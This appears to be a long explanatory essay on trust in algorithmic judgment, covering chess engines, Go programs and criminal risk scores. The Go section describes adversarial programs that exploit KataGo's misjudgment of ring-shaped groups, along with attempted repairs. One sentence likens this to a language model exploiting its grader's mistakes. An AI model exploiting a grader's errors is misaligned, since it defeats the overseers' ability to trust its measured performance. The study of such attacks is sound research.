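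The attacker needs only one good move, but all of the defender's moves must fail. The highest label in this ending was 61 half-moves, so the queen's side needs at most 31 moves to win. About 90% of the positions got a label. In the rest, most of which are draws, the queen's side cannot force mate. Provided that the programmer made no mistakes, the program's verdict is a proof rather than an estimate of whether a position looks promising.

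Strong players knew this ending less well than they thought. The American grandmaster Walter Browne failed to win it within fifty moves from one of the hardest positions. The world champions Karpov and Kasparov also failed when they tried it hurriedly in a tournament press room. Peter Leko, then 14 and staying at Friedel's house, failed one evening, worked out the method in bed, and won without error at breakfast.

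In 1983 Thompson's database overturned an analysis that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851. They had concluded that a knight could hold out against two bishops by reaching a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the attacker can't break. The database showed that the bishops generally win, although they may need 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. The endgame specialist John Roycroft had questioned the old analysis in 1972, but according to Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, refuting it definitively took two independent computer analyses.

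Experts had also believed since 1634 that queen against two bishops was usually a draw, until Thompson found wins that took up to 71 moves. But computation sometimes supported human judgment. In the 1900s the Latvian player Friedrich Amelung argued that two knights could not hold out against rook and bishop. Max Euwe, a former world champion, wrote in 1940 that the rook and bishop had excellent winning chances but that Amelung had gone too far. Stiller's computation largely supported Amelung.

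### Why FIDE did not follow the proofs

These discoveries created a problem for FIDE, the world chess federation. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Ruy López proposed the limit in 1561, long before anyone knew that some wins require more moves than it allows.

For a while, FIDE allowed exceptions to the fifty-move limit. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, traces them to 1928. Haworth, in *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation*, dates the first to 1974, but Hashemi quotes laws from 1965 that already permitted them. By Haworth's account, FIDE then allowed 100 moves in particular endings, adding one in 1978, another in 1982 and a third in 1984. In 1988, as Thompson's results accumulated, it switched to 75 moves for six endings, including two bishops against a knight. Stiller found in 1991 that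 rook and bishop against two knights could take 223 moves. FIDE then gave up on exceptions and in 1992 restored the fifty-move limit for every ending.

Other accounts put the last two changes later. Hashemi dates the 75-move rule to 1989. Golubenko (2026), in *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)*, gives the same date for that rule and 2001 for the return to fifty moves. The laws were probably printed in 1989, after the rule had changed, since Hashemi relies on an edition published that year. Haworth cites a 1993 article on the return to fifty moves, so 2001 must be too late. Hashemi writes only that the fifty-move limit applied everywhere "by 2001", which is consistent with a change in 1992.

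Golubenko, an Estonian trainer, questions the logic of restoring the old 50-move limit just when computers were finding more wins that took longer. FIDE was concerned about the defender and the organiser. In 1989 Ivan Nikolić and Goran Arsović played for 269 moves and more than 20 hours under the longer allowance, and drew. Few people could have won the newly discovered endings anyway. Since 2014 a game has ended in a draw after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move, even if neither player claims one.

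A tablebase proves who would win with perfect play, but it can't determine how long a tired defender should have to play on while the opponent looks for the win. FIDE accepted the proof but made its own decision about the fifty-move rule. Haworth disagreed and argued for waiving the limit where a player can demonstrably achieve the win. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, has taken a position like Haworth's. Since 2014 its international federation has let players claim a win or a draw from a tablebase regardless of the fifty-move rule, which makes the tablebase's result binding.

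Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, roughly 424 trillion positions, and work on eight-piece endings continues. A game starts with 32 pieces, so players have to rely on an engine's estimate for most of it.

### How an engine reaches a verdict without proof

An engine searches forward from the current position. When it has to stop, it applies an evaluation function, a formula or network that turns a position into a number. A value of +1 means White has an advantage worth about one pawn, and a negative value means Black is better. The engine then works back through the possible moves, assuming White will choose the highest number available and Black the lowest.

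Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has two replies to each. The invented figures below are the evaluations after each reply.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | +1.2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Move the knight | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Castle | +0.1 | not examined | +0.1 at most |

Black's second reply to taking the pawn traps White's queen, so the capture is worse than it first looks. Moving the knight guarantees White at least +0.3. Once the engine finds a reply that holds castling to +0.1, it can skip Black's other reply, because castling is already worse than moving the knight.

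Skipping branches matters because the tree grows so fast. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking 12 half-moves ahead means 30¹², or about 530 million billion, final positions. If the engine always examined the best moves first, it could reach the same answer by evaluating about 1.5 billion of them.

The engine's choice of move still depends on where its search stops. Suppose White loses the knight one half-move after the +0.3 position, so that the position's true value is −2.8. The engine must then examine the second reply to castling. If that reply gives +0.2, castling is worth +0.1 and becomes the best move.

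Engines can evaluate the same position differently. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko had ten engine versions search 12 half-moves ahead from a position in a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca. The evaluations ranged from +0.20 to −0.35, so they differed on which side stood better. One version of the engine Shredder gave −0.35 and the next gave 0.00.

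Until 2017, the leading engines used evaluation functions that people had written. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then adds or subtracts fractions for features such as an exposed king. A credit scorecard also adds up points, but in chess, grandmasters and programmers chose many of the points by judgment. The function could include only what those grandmasters could put into words, and players can't always explain their judgments. In 2024, one commentator said he couldn't explain a weakness in a position, but that it was "quite ugly" to look at.

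Engines made up for crude evaluation by examining enormous numbers of positions. Anicker estimates that a grandmaster examines perhaps 100 positions a move and a machine more than 10 million. In 1989, after beating IBM's Deep Thought twice, Kasparov predicted that it would approach grandmaster level within two or three years. The Spectator thought this optimistic unless the machine became far better at strategy.

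In February 1996 Kasparov lost a game to its successor, Deep Blue, an event that Time's *KASPAROV* called "species-defining". He still won the match but lost the 1997 rematch. He suspected, but never proved, that a strong player had secretly helped the machine. Anicker finds the suspicion reasonable for its time, because Deep Blue calculated better than any human but handled long-term plans poorly, so a grandmaster's help could have made it stronger.

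### Can a weaker player judge the champions?

By 2006 people were using engines to judge players as well as moves. Guid and Bratko (2006) tried to identify the best player of all time by analysing world championship matches with the engine Crafty. For each move, they compared Crafty's evaluation of its own first choice with its evaluation of the move the champion had played. If the first choice was worth +0.50 and the champion's move +0.35, the champion had lost 0.15. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, had the smallest average loss.

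Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions it was assessing. Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, objected strongly in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), arguing that the method rewarded players for resembling Crafty. Crafty would come top by definition, he wrote, and much stronger engines would score worse because they would find moves that Crafty misjudged. In one game against Nigel Short, for example, Kasparov played a bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Crafty assessed it as losing more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best moves.

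Guid and Bratko answered with a small calculation, printed alongside Riis's review. Suppose each position has one best move and ten inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability q, and each chooses among the inferior moves at random when they miss it. The player then gets credit if both find the best move or if both make the same mistake:

- Share of moves credited = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/10

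If the engine finds the best move only 70% of the time, a player who finds 90% of the best moves scores 63.3%, one who finds 80% scores 56.6%, and one who finds 70% scores 49.9%. These scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly. Under these assumptions, any engine that does better than choosing among the eleven moves at random will also rank the players correctly, given enough positions.

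The weak point is the assumption that the engine and the players make their mistakes independently. Suppose the third player, who finds the best move 70% of the time, chooses moves in a similar way to the engine, so that half of the player's mistakes are the same as the engine's. Those shared mistakes cover 15% of positions and now count in the player's favor. If the player's other mistakes all come where the engine is right, the two agree on the best move in another 55%. The player then matches the engine in 70% of positions and ranks first, despite being the weakest of the three. Riis was in effect claiming that Capablanca, who liked simple positions, had benefited in this way.

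Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested whether the ranking could be trusted. They limited Crafty to searches of 2 to 12 half-moves, which made it much weaker at the shallowest depths, and drew 100 samples of 500 positions. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with the stronger engines Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. All three ranked Capablanca above Euwe and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion.

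Champions with similar scores were harder to rank. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, and Rybka 3 did the reverse. Bobby Fischer scored considerably better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty. Guid and Bratko conceded that an engine's style may affect the ranking to a limited extent. They also warned that Capablanca's result partly reflected his easier positions.

The follow-up studies largely answer the complaint that Crafty was too weak, but they answer the complaint about style less well. All these engines judged positions by search and hand-written evaluation, so they could share a bias toward quiet play. A weak engine can evidently rank players over thousands of moves if the differences between them are large, but that doesn't make it reliable on a single unusual move, as Kasparov's bishop shows.

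Riis had another objection, which would apply even to a stronger engine. With perfect play, every position is a win for one side or a draw. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, and the best move against a human depends on what that human is likely to get wrong. Thompson's tablebase had the same limitation and would sometimes give away its queen in a drawn position, because doing so did not change the result. An engine's preference among drawing moves is therefore partly a guess about which positions are difficult, and people may find different positions difficult.

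### When people could still improve the machine

Soon after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player used a computer during the game. People were meant to supply the plans while the computer checked the calculations. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They won largely because they were good at deciding which lines to examine and which program to believe.

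This period ended when engines learned to evaluate positions without human advice. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used a neural network, a program whose many numerical settings come from training. AlphaZero started by playing random moves against itself and used the results of its games to correct its evaluations. If it had rated a position as favourable for White and White then lost, training lowered its rating of similar positions. Over millions of games, these corrections replaced the advice that grandmasters had given for earlier engines.

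Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles, beat the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves. It rediscovered many human principles and departed from others. Players had usually considered it slow to push the edge pawns early in the game, but the new engines did it often, and grandmasters copied them. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020. This made its evaluations more reliable but harder to explain, because no one had written down the considerations behind them.

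Most of the evidence that human help became useless to engines is testimony from players. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title who said, while commentating in 2024, that about ten years earlier he would have faced a supercomputer without fear if he had a laptop. By 2024 he doubted that he could improve a supercomputer's play by working with it. Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top twenty players, said in 2023 that people could no longer correct engines. Neither player had reason to understate his own contribution, but neither described an experiment. Their testimony also concerns only the objective quality of moves, and a person can still steer an engine towards a particular opponent's weaknesses.

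### From no engine on air to an evaluation bar

Anicker studied 271 hours of commentary from eleven major tournaments between 2013 and 2024 to trace how engines gained authority in public. At the 2013 world championship, the commentators chose to work without an engine because they wanted to explain what a person might think at first glance, and feared that showing the best move would reduce every game to whether the players found it. But anyone running an engine on a laptop at home could see when the grandmasters on air were wrong.

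As a compromise, broadcasts began showing an evaluation bar beside the board in 2014. The bar shows which side the engine favours and by how much, but not the move behind the judgment. Viewers can see from a sudden swing that someone has made a mistake, and the commentators then have to work out what it was. Anicker found that commentators usually based their assessments on the bar and quickly withdrew or qualified opinions that conflicted with it. The engine's verdict was formally advisory, but a commentator who ignored it would have had to explain why to an audience that could see the bar.

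The vocabulary of chess also changed. When commentators praised a move that the engine did not rate highly, they tended to call it good "practically speaking". The phrase occurs only 24 times in the transcripts' 2.2 million words, so it is just an illustration. The term "accuracy" is stronger evidence. It had no technical meaning in chess a few years earlier, and it now refers to how closely a player's moves match those the engine rates best. Chess websites report it after ordinary amateur games. They also define a mistake as a drop in the engine's evaluation and a blunder as a larger drop.

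Under these definitions, engines determine how well people played, as Crafty was meant to in 2006. That standard can change, because a new version of an engine may evaluate the same position differently. The standard also leaves out some of the skill Riis described. Many elite players now deliberately choose slightly inferior opening moves to avoid lines their opponents have memorised from an engine. Such a move lowers the player's accuracy even when it raises the chance of winning.

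Preparation with engines also gives players moves they do not fully understand. In 2024, one commentator described a "terrible" disconnect between a modern player's computer preparation and the player's own grasp of the position. An engine shows the right move, but the player has to work out the reason for it. Players cannot use an engine during the game, so they may go wrong soon after the opponent departs from the expected line.

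### The Niemann dispute and what a matching move proves

Players who accept an engine's evaluation of a move may still reject that evaluation as evidence about the person who played it. On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, beat world champion Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann acknowledged using an engine in some online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating at the board.

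Amateur investigators searched Niemann's games for moves that matched engine choices, and some circulated games in which every move they counted matched. The method was unsound, partly because it compared each move with the choices of many engines. Suppose an honest player matches one particular engine on 60% of moves, but matches at least one of a large group on 85%. The chance of matching on 25 moves in a row is about 1 in 350,000 with the single engine and about 1 in 58 with the group. A grandmaster plays hundreds of games, so a few perfect matches with the group would be unremarkable.

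A careful test starts with an estimate of how often a player of a given strength should match one engine. If the estimate is 55% and the player makes 200 relevant moves in a tournament, the expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7. A player with 124 matches is two standard deviations above expectation, but about two in 100 honest players would do as well by luck. The test also misses careful cheating. A player who consults an engine on three critical moves adds at most three matches, less than half a standard deviation, and three moves can be enough to win several games.

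Julian Wan of Ann Arbor, a reader of the original Crafty study, raised this problem in 2006 in feedback published with Riis's review. He pointed out that frequent agreement with a program need not be proof of computer assistance, since in simple positions it may just show that the player has good judgment. The problem gets worse as engines become better teaching tools, because honest players spend years learning to play like them.

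In October 2022, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It found no conclusive evidence that he had cheated at the board. For online games, Chess.com had evidence besides the moves, such as when a player switched to another window. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who uses statistics to detect cheating, found no evidence of it in Niemann's games at the board.

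Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason.

People could accept the engine's assessment of Niemann's moves and still disagree about whether he had cheated. However much engines improve, the quality of moves alone can't prove where they came from. A finding of cheating can also end a career, while a blunder flagged by an engine only hurts a player's pride. People therefore wanted safeguards like those of a court, including evidence other than the moves and a chance for the accused to answer it.

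### Why players gave way

Players accepted engines as judges of moves mainly because anyone could test them. A sceptical grandmaster could play one at home and lose. Chess ratings also give a rough idea of the gap. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and Anicker cites an estimate of 3642 for Stockfish in April 2025. In the rating system, a player's expected score depends on the difference:

- Expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(760/400)) = 0.012

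Carlsen at his best could thus expect about one point from every 80 games, counting a draw as half a point. The figure is approximate because engines get their ratings from games against one another, and those ratings are not quite on the same scale as human ones. Even so, the engines are clearly stronger.

Chess professionals also had no practical way to avoid using engines. A player who refused to prepare with one would soon lose to someone who did, whereas clinicians could ignore a formula for decades because few people counted their mistakes. Each player could start using an engine without approval from an institution or government, and the results arrived within days.

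Players also kept the part of the game that most of them cared about. An engine judges moves before and after a game, but the players choose the moves during it, and the result stands however badly the engine rates their moves. People watch chess to see other people struggle, and the evaluation bar makes the struggle easier to follow. According to Anicker, the sport gained viewers, tournaments and prize money as engines took over. Organisers now favour faster games, partly because players make more mistakes in them.

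Experienced professionals had spent years studying classic games, and that knowledge became less valuable once teenagers could learn at home from engines that played better than the professionals did. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest undisputed world champion at 18. Other players found new work explaining games to online audiences, using engines to check their analysis. During the 2024 qualifying tournament for the world championship, one elite player said he would not play if he couldn't make videos about his games.

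However, an engine's wins show that its moves are better on the whole, but are weak evidence of how well it judges rare kinds of position. A program can beat every human opponent and still misjudge some of those positions badly, as researchers later showed with Go.

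## Go programs and the errors behind their strength, 2016 to 2026

Chess players shared the authority to judge moves with their programs for about twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, while Go players lost theirs in about two years. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. No stone is worth more than another, so programmers could not start from piece values as they had in chess. Until 2015, the best programs played at amateur level.

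Players therefore depended heavily on the opinions of masters. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record in professional games. Professionals stopped playing it soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor in 1996.

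### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, combined search with two neural networks. The policy network suggested moves, and the value network estimated each side's chance of winning. The policy network learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. The value network learned to predict the winners of those self-play games. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee had won 18 world titles and had expected to lose at most one game.

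In game two against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was so odd that a commentator checked his screens for a mistake. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes Fan Hui as saying that the move went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. For the rest of the game, the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose. Lee resigned when he was more than ten points behind. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the commentators' doubts had made his team less confident. Even the program's makers were still treating the professionals as the better judges.

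Lee won game four. His 78th move was another that AlphaGo had rated extremely unlikely, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake from which it never recovered. Hassabis wrote that the program "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of the value network. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that the network put AlphaGo's chances at about 70% on move 79 and that the estimate collapsed only on move 87. DeepMind's programmers admitted that they were not strong enough at Go to test the program for such weaknesses themselves.

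By game five, people were less sure what counted as a mistake. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating on the match, thought AlphaGo's 48th move looked like one, but Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) suggested it could have been a creative new idea. Another professional, Song Taegon, had said after game four that players were reconsidering moves they had regarded as bad. Lee, however, said after the match that he didn't feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him.

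The following year's results made that view hard to defend. A stronger version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and in May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's conclusion that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". Within months of the match, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, as did the later AlphaZero.

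### The winning percentage as a teacher

Free programs built on similar principles appeared in 2017 and let players at home get an estimated chance of winning for any position. DeepMind also published a teaching tool with such estimates for 6,000 openings. A player reviewing a game can compare each move with the one the program prefers. If the program gives Black a 62% chance of winning after its preferred move and 55% after the move Black played, Black's move was worse by seven percentage points. Commentators can use the same estimates to say who is ahead, which the professionals in Seoul had struggled to do.

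The percentage estimates the chance of winning, whereas players had usually judged a position by counting territory. A program that maximises its chance of winning will choose a nearly certain win by a point and a half over a riskier win by twenty, so it may give up points without its estimate falling. The estimate also comes from games the program played against itself, so an amateur who cannot find the right moves may have a much lower chance of winning from a position rated at 90%.

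Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used these percentages to measure how professionals' play had changed. They analyzed 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the program KataGo chose its own alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two options. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates, so the move described above as seven points worse would score 93.

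Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. Players also departed earlier from sequences that had occurred in previous games. Shin and colleagues compared the first new move in each game with all the other moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game:

- Other moves improved by 0.598 percentage points.
- First new moves improved by 0.598 + 0.515 = 1.113 points.
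- First new moves had been 0.608 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, and were 0.608 − 0.515 = 0.093 points worse afterwards.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if KataGo's estimates are right, an improvement of 0.6 points per move would leave a player about 18 points better off after the opening against an unimproved opponent. The paper's title claims more than its figures for new moves support. New moves had almost stopped being worse than familiar ones, but they had not become better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

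Players did more than memorise the program's moves. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, and quality still rose among the other 60%. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game had left known sequences. The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from an earlier study by Shin and others, which *Computers and chess masters* summarises. Korean professionals serving in the army, without access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The same review describes work by Choi and others in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

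Players learned from KataGo, or programs much like it, and KataGo then graded their moves. Riis complained of a similar circularity when Crafty graded the chess champions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched such a program's choices far more often since 2017, and some of the measured improvement could be imitation. Results between professionals can't show how much is real, because someone still loses every game even if everyone improves. But most of the improvement is probably real, because KataGo is much stronger than any professional, an advantage Crafty did not have over the chess champions.

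Beheim examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that Go programs had disturbed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The analysis concentrates on the very first moves, so it does not rule out larger changes later in the opening.

### The weak player that beat KataGo

By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

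The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much deeper fault.

In these games KataGo builds a large group of stones in a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the group, and the capture decides the game. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's misjudgment in game four had lasted eight moves, and its estimated chance of winning was never that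 high.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. By the formula used for chess ratings, a 97% score would place the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. But the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, including beginners, so a single rating cannot describe its strength.

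People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

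### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a repaired version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions a move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and repair, so that the program would learn from a wider range of traps. The other used a different type of network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it therefore learned a local test of whether a group was safe, which failed on large rings. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer,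 which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, with these results when the defender examined about 65,000 positions a move.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, KataGo version of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The winning strategies were all variations on the ring. The differences hardly matter to a human, but a program that had learned to handle one shape could still fail on another. Since changing the network did not remove the fault, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side learns to attack or defend a ring.

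One adversary also found a trap that did not involve a ring. It got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games this way when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but the trap worked less well against deeper search.

The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained against the program from the nine rounds won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched about 4,000. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the program to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become secure if it trained against enough different attacks, but none of their defences made a program secure.

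### Accuracy on average and accuracy under attack

KataGo's victories show that it judges positions well when both sides are simply trying to play good Go, but they are weak evidence of how it handles positions that someone has chosen because KataGo misjudges them. If a ring decided one in 10,000 games between ordinary players, a test on 1,000 of their games, picked at random, would have about a 90% chance of including no such game, and KataGo could get a perfect score. But an opponent who knows how to build the ring can make it appear in almost every game. A larger random test would give a better estimate of how rare the problem is, but it would not make KataGo any safer against that opponent.

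Someone studying Go would rarely meet a decisive ring. Using the same invented figure, a player who reviewed three games a week would see one about once in 64 years. The players in those games were trying to beat each other and had no reason to mislead a program that would analyse the game afterwards. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before they did. Students can therefore reasonably keep learning from the program, especially as a wrong verdict gives them only one bad lesson.

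But those years of use were poor evidence that KataGo was secure, since few people had tried to fool it. There is less reason to rely on KataGo when someone gains from its mistakes, as an opponent does in a game against it. Its estimated chance of winning would give little warning that it was being fooled, and an amateur who has learned to watch for rings of stones would notice the danger sooner. A language model can similarly gain from its grader's mistakes when its training rewards whatever the grader approves.

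## Risk scores in criminal sentencing and the resistance to them, 2002 to 2026

Judges in criminal courts have mostly been free to ignore statistical risk scores, and many have done so. *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), a supplement to their study of Virginia's courts, lists 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The scores are nearly always advisory, and judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania disregarded much of the advice.

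A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested or convicted again. Most such tools add up points for facts about a person, as Burgess's parole table did in 1928.

### How Pennsylvania's score works

In July 2020, Pennsylvania's courts began using a fairly typical instrument, which *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes in detail. It uses the defendant's age, gender, number of prior convictions, type of current offence and any juvenile court record. The points for each answer depend on how strongly it was associated with reconviction in past cases. For example, a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, places the defendant at low, typical or high risk of a new conviction within three years of release. Like the formulas that clinicians objected to, the score describes a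 group, so a judge can't tell from it what one defendant will do.

Age can account for more than a quarter of the scale, and being 20 years old raises a defendant's score. Judges, however, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame.

If a defendant scores low or high, the instrument produces a recommendation that the judge seek "Additional Information", usually a presentence report in which a probation officer describes the defendant's history and circumstances. The state hoped these reports would help judges identify people who could safely receive a sentence other than prison. The recommendation does not directly concern the sentence, and it is not binding. A judge may decline to order the report, or may order it and then give the same sentence they would have given without it.

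### A secret score in Wisconsin

The best-known legal challenge to a risk score came from Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, under an agreement that let the judge take the shooting charges into account.

Loomis's presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe instrument which rates a defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime,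 Loomis's record and the risk scores, and gave him six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that the use of COMPAS risk scores in his sentencing had denied him due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the appeal but restricted how judges could use the scores.

Loomis first complained about secrecy, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how COMPAS weighed each fact. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defendant never had a chance to answer. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought Loomis's position was different because he had seen his scores, along with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes.

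This answer covers only factual errors, not errors in the formula. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to old arrests, Loomis could not have found that out by checking that he had 12 of them. Americans who are denied a credit card are entitled to know the principal reasons, but Loomis could not learn the principal reasons for his score.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS judged him by other people's behaviour. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. It expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it. In effect, this allowed for Meehl's "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The court agreed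 that a sentence determined by group data might violate due process, but thought a score could help a judge who also considered the other factors in the case.

His third objection was that COMPAS considered gender. The court allowed the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would produce inaccurate scores for both. Lenders, by contrast, may not discriminate by sex even if doing so would make a credit score more accurate.

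Under the ruling, a risk score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
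- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

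These limits are hard to apply consistently. The court let judges use a low score to divert an offender who would otherwise go to prison, but a judge who does this is using the score to decide who goes to prison. Another offender may then go to prison partly for lacking a low score. The court avoided this problem in Loomis's case by finding that the trial judge had given the scores little or no weight. Before the appeal, the judge had refused Loomis a new sentencing hearing and said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, but nobody could test that claim.

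The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was also mixed. A New York study had found its predictions satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prisons could not recommend using it for individuals. A second report, in 2010, found it reliable overall, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood.

### How both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right

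The warning about minority offenders reflected a dispute that had begun two months before the ruling. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, published an analysis of COMPAS scores for 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, so a high rating meant much the same for a Black defendant as for a white one.

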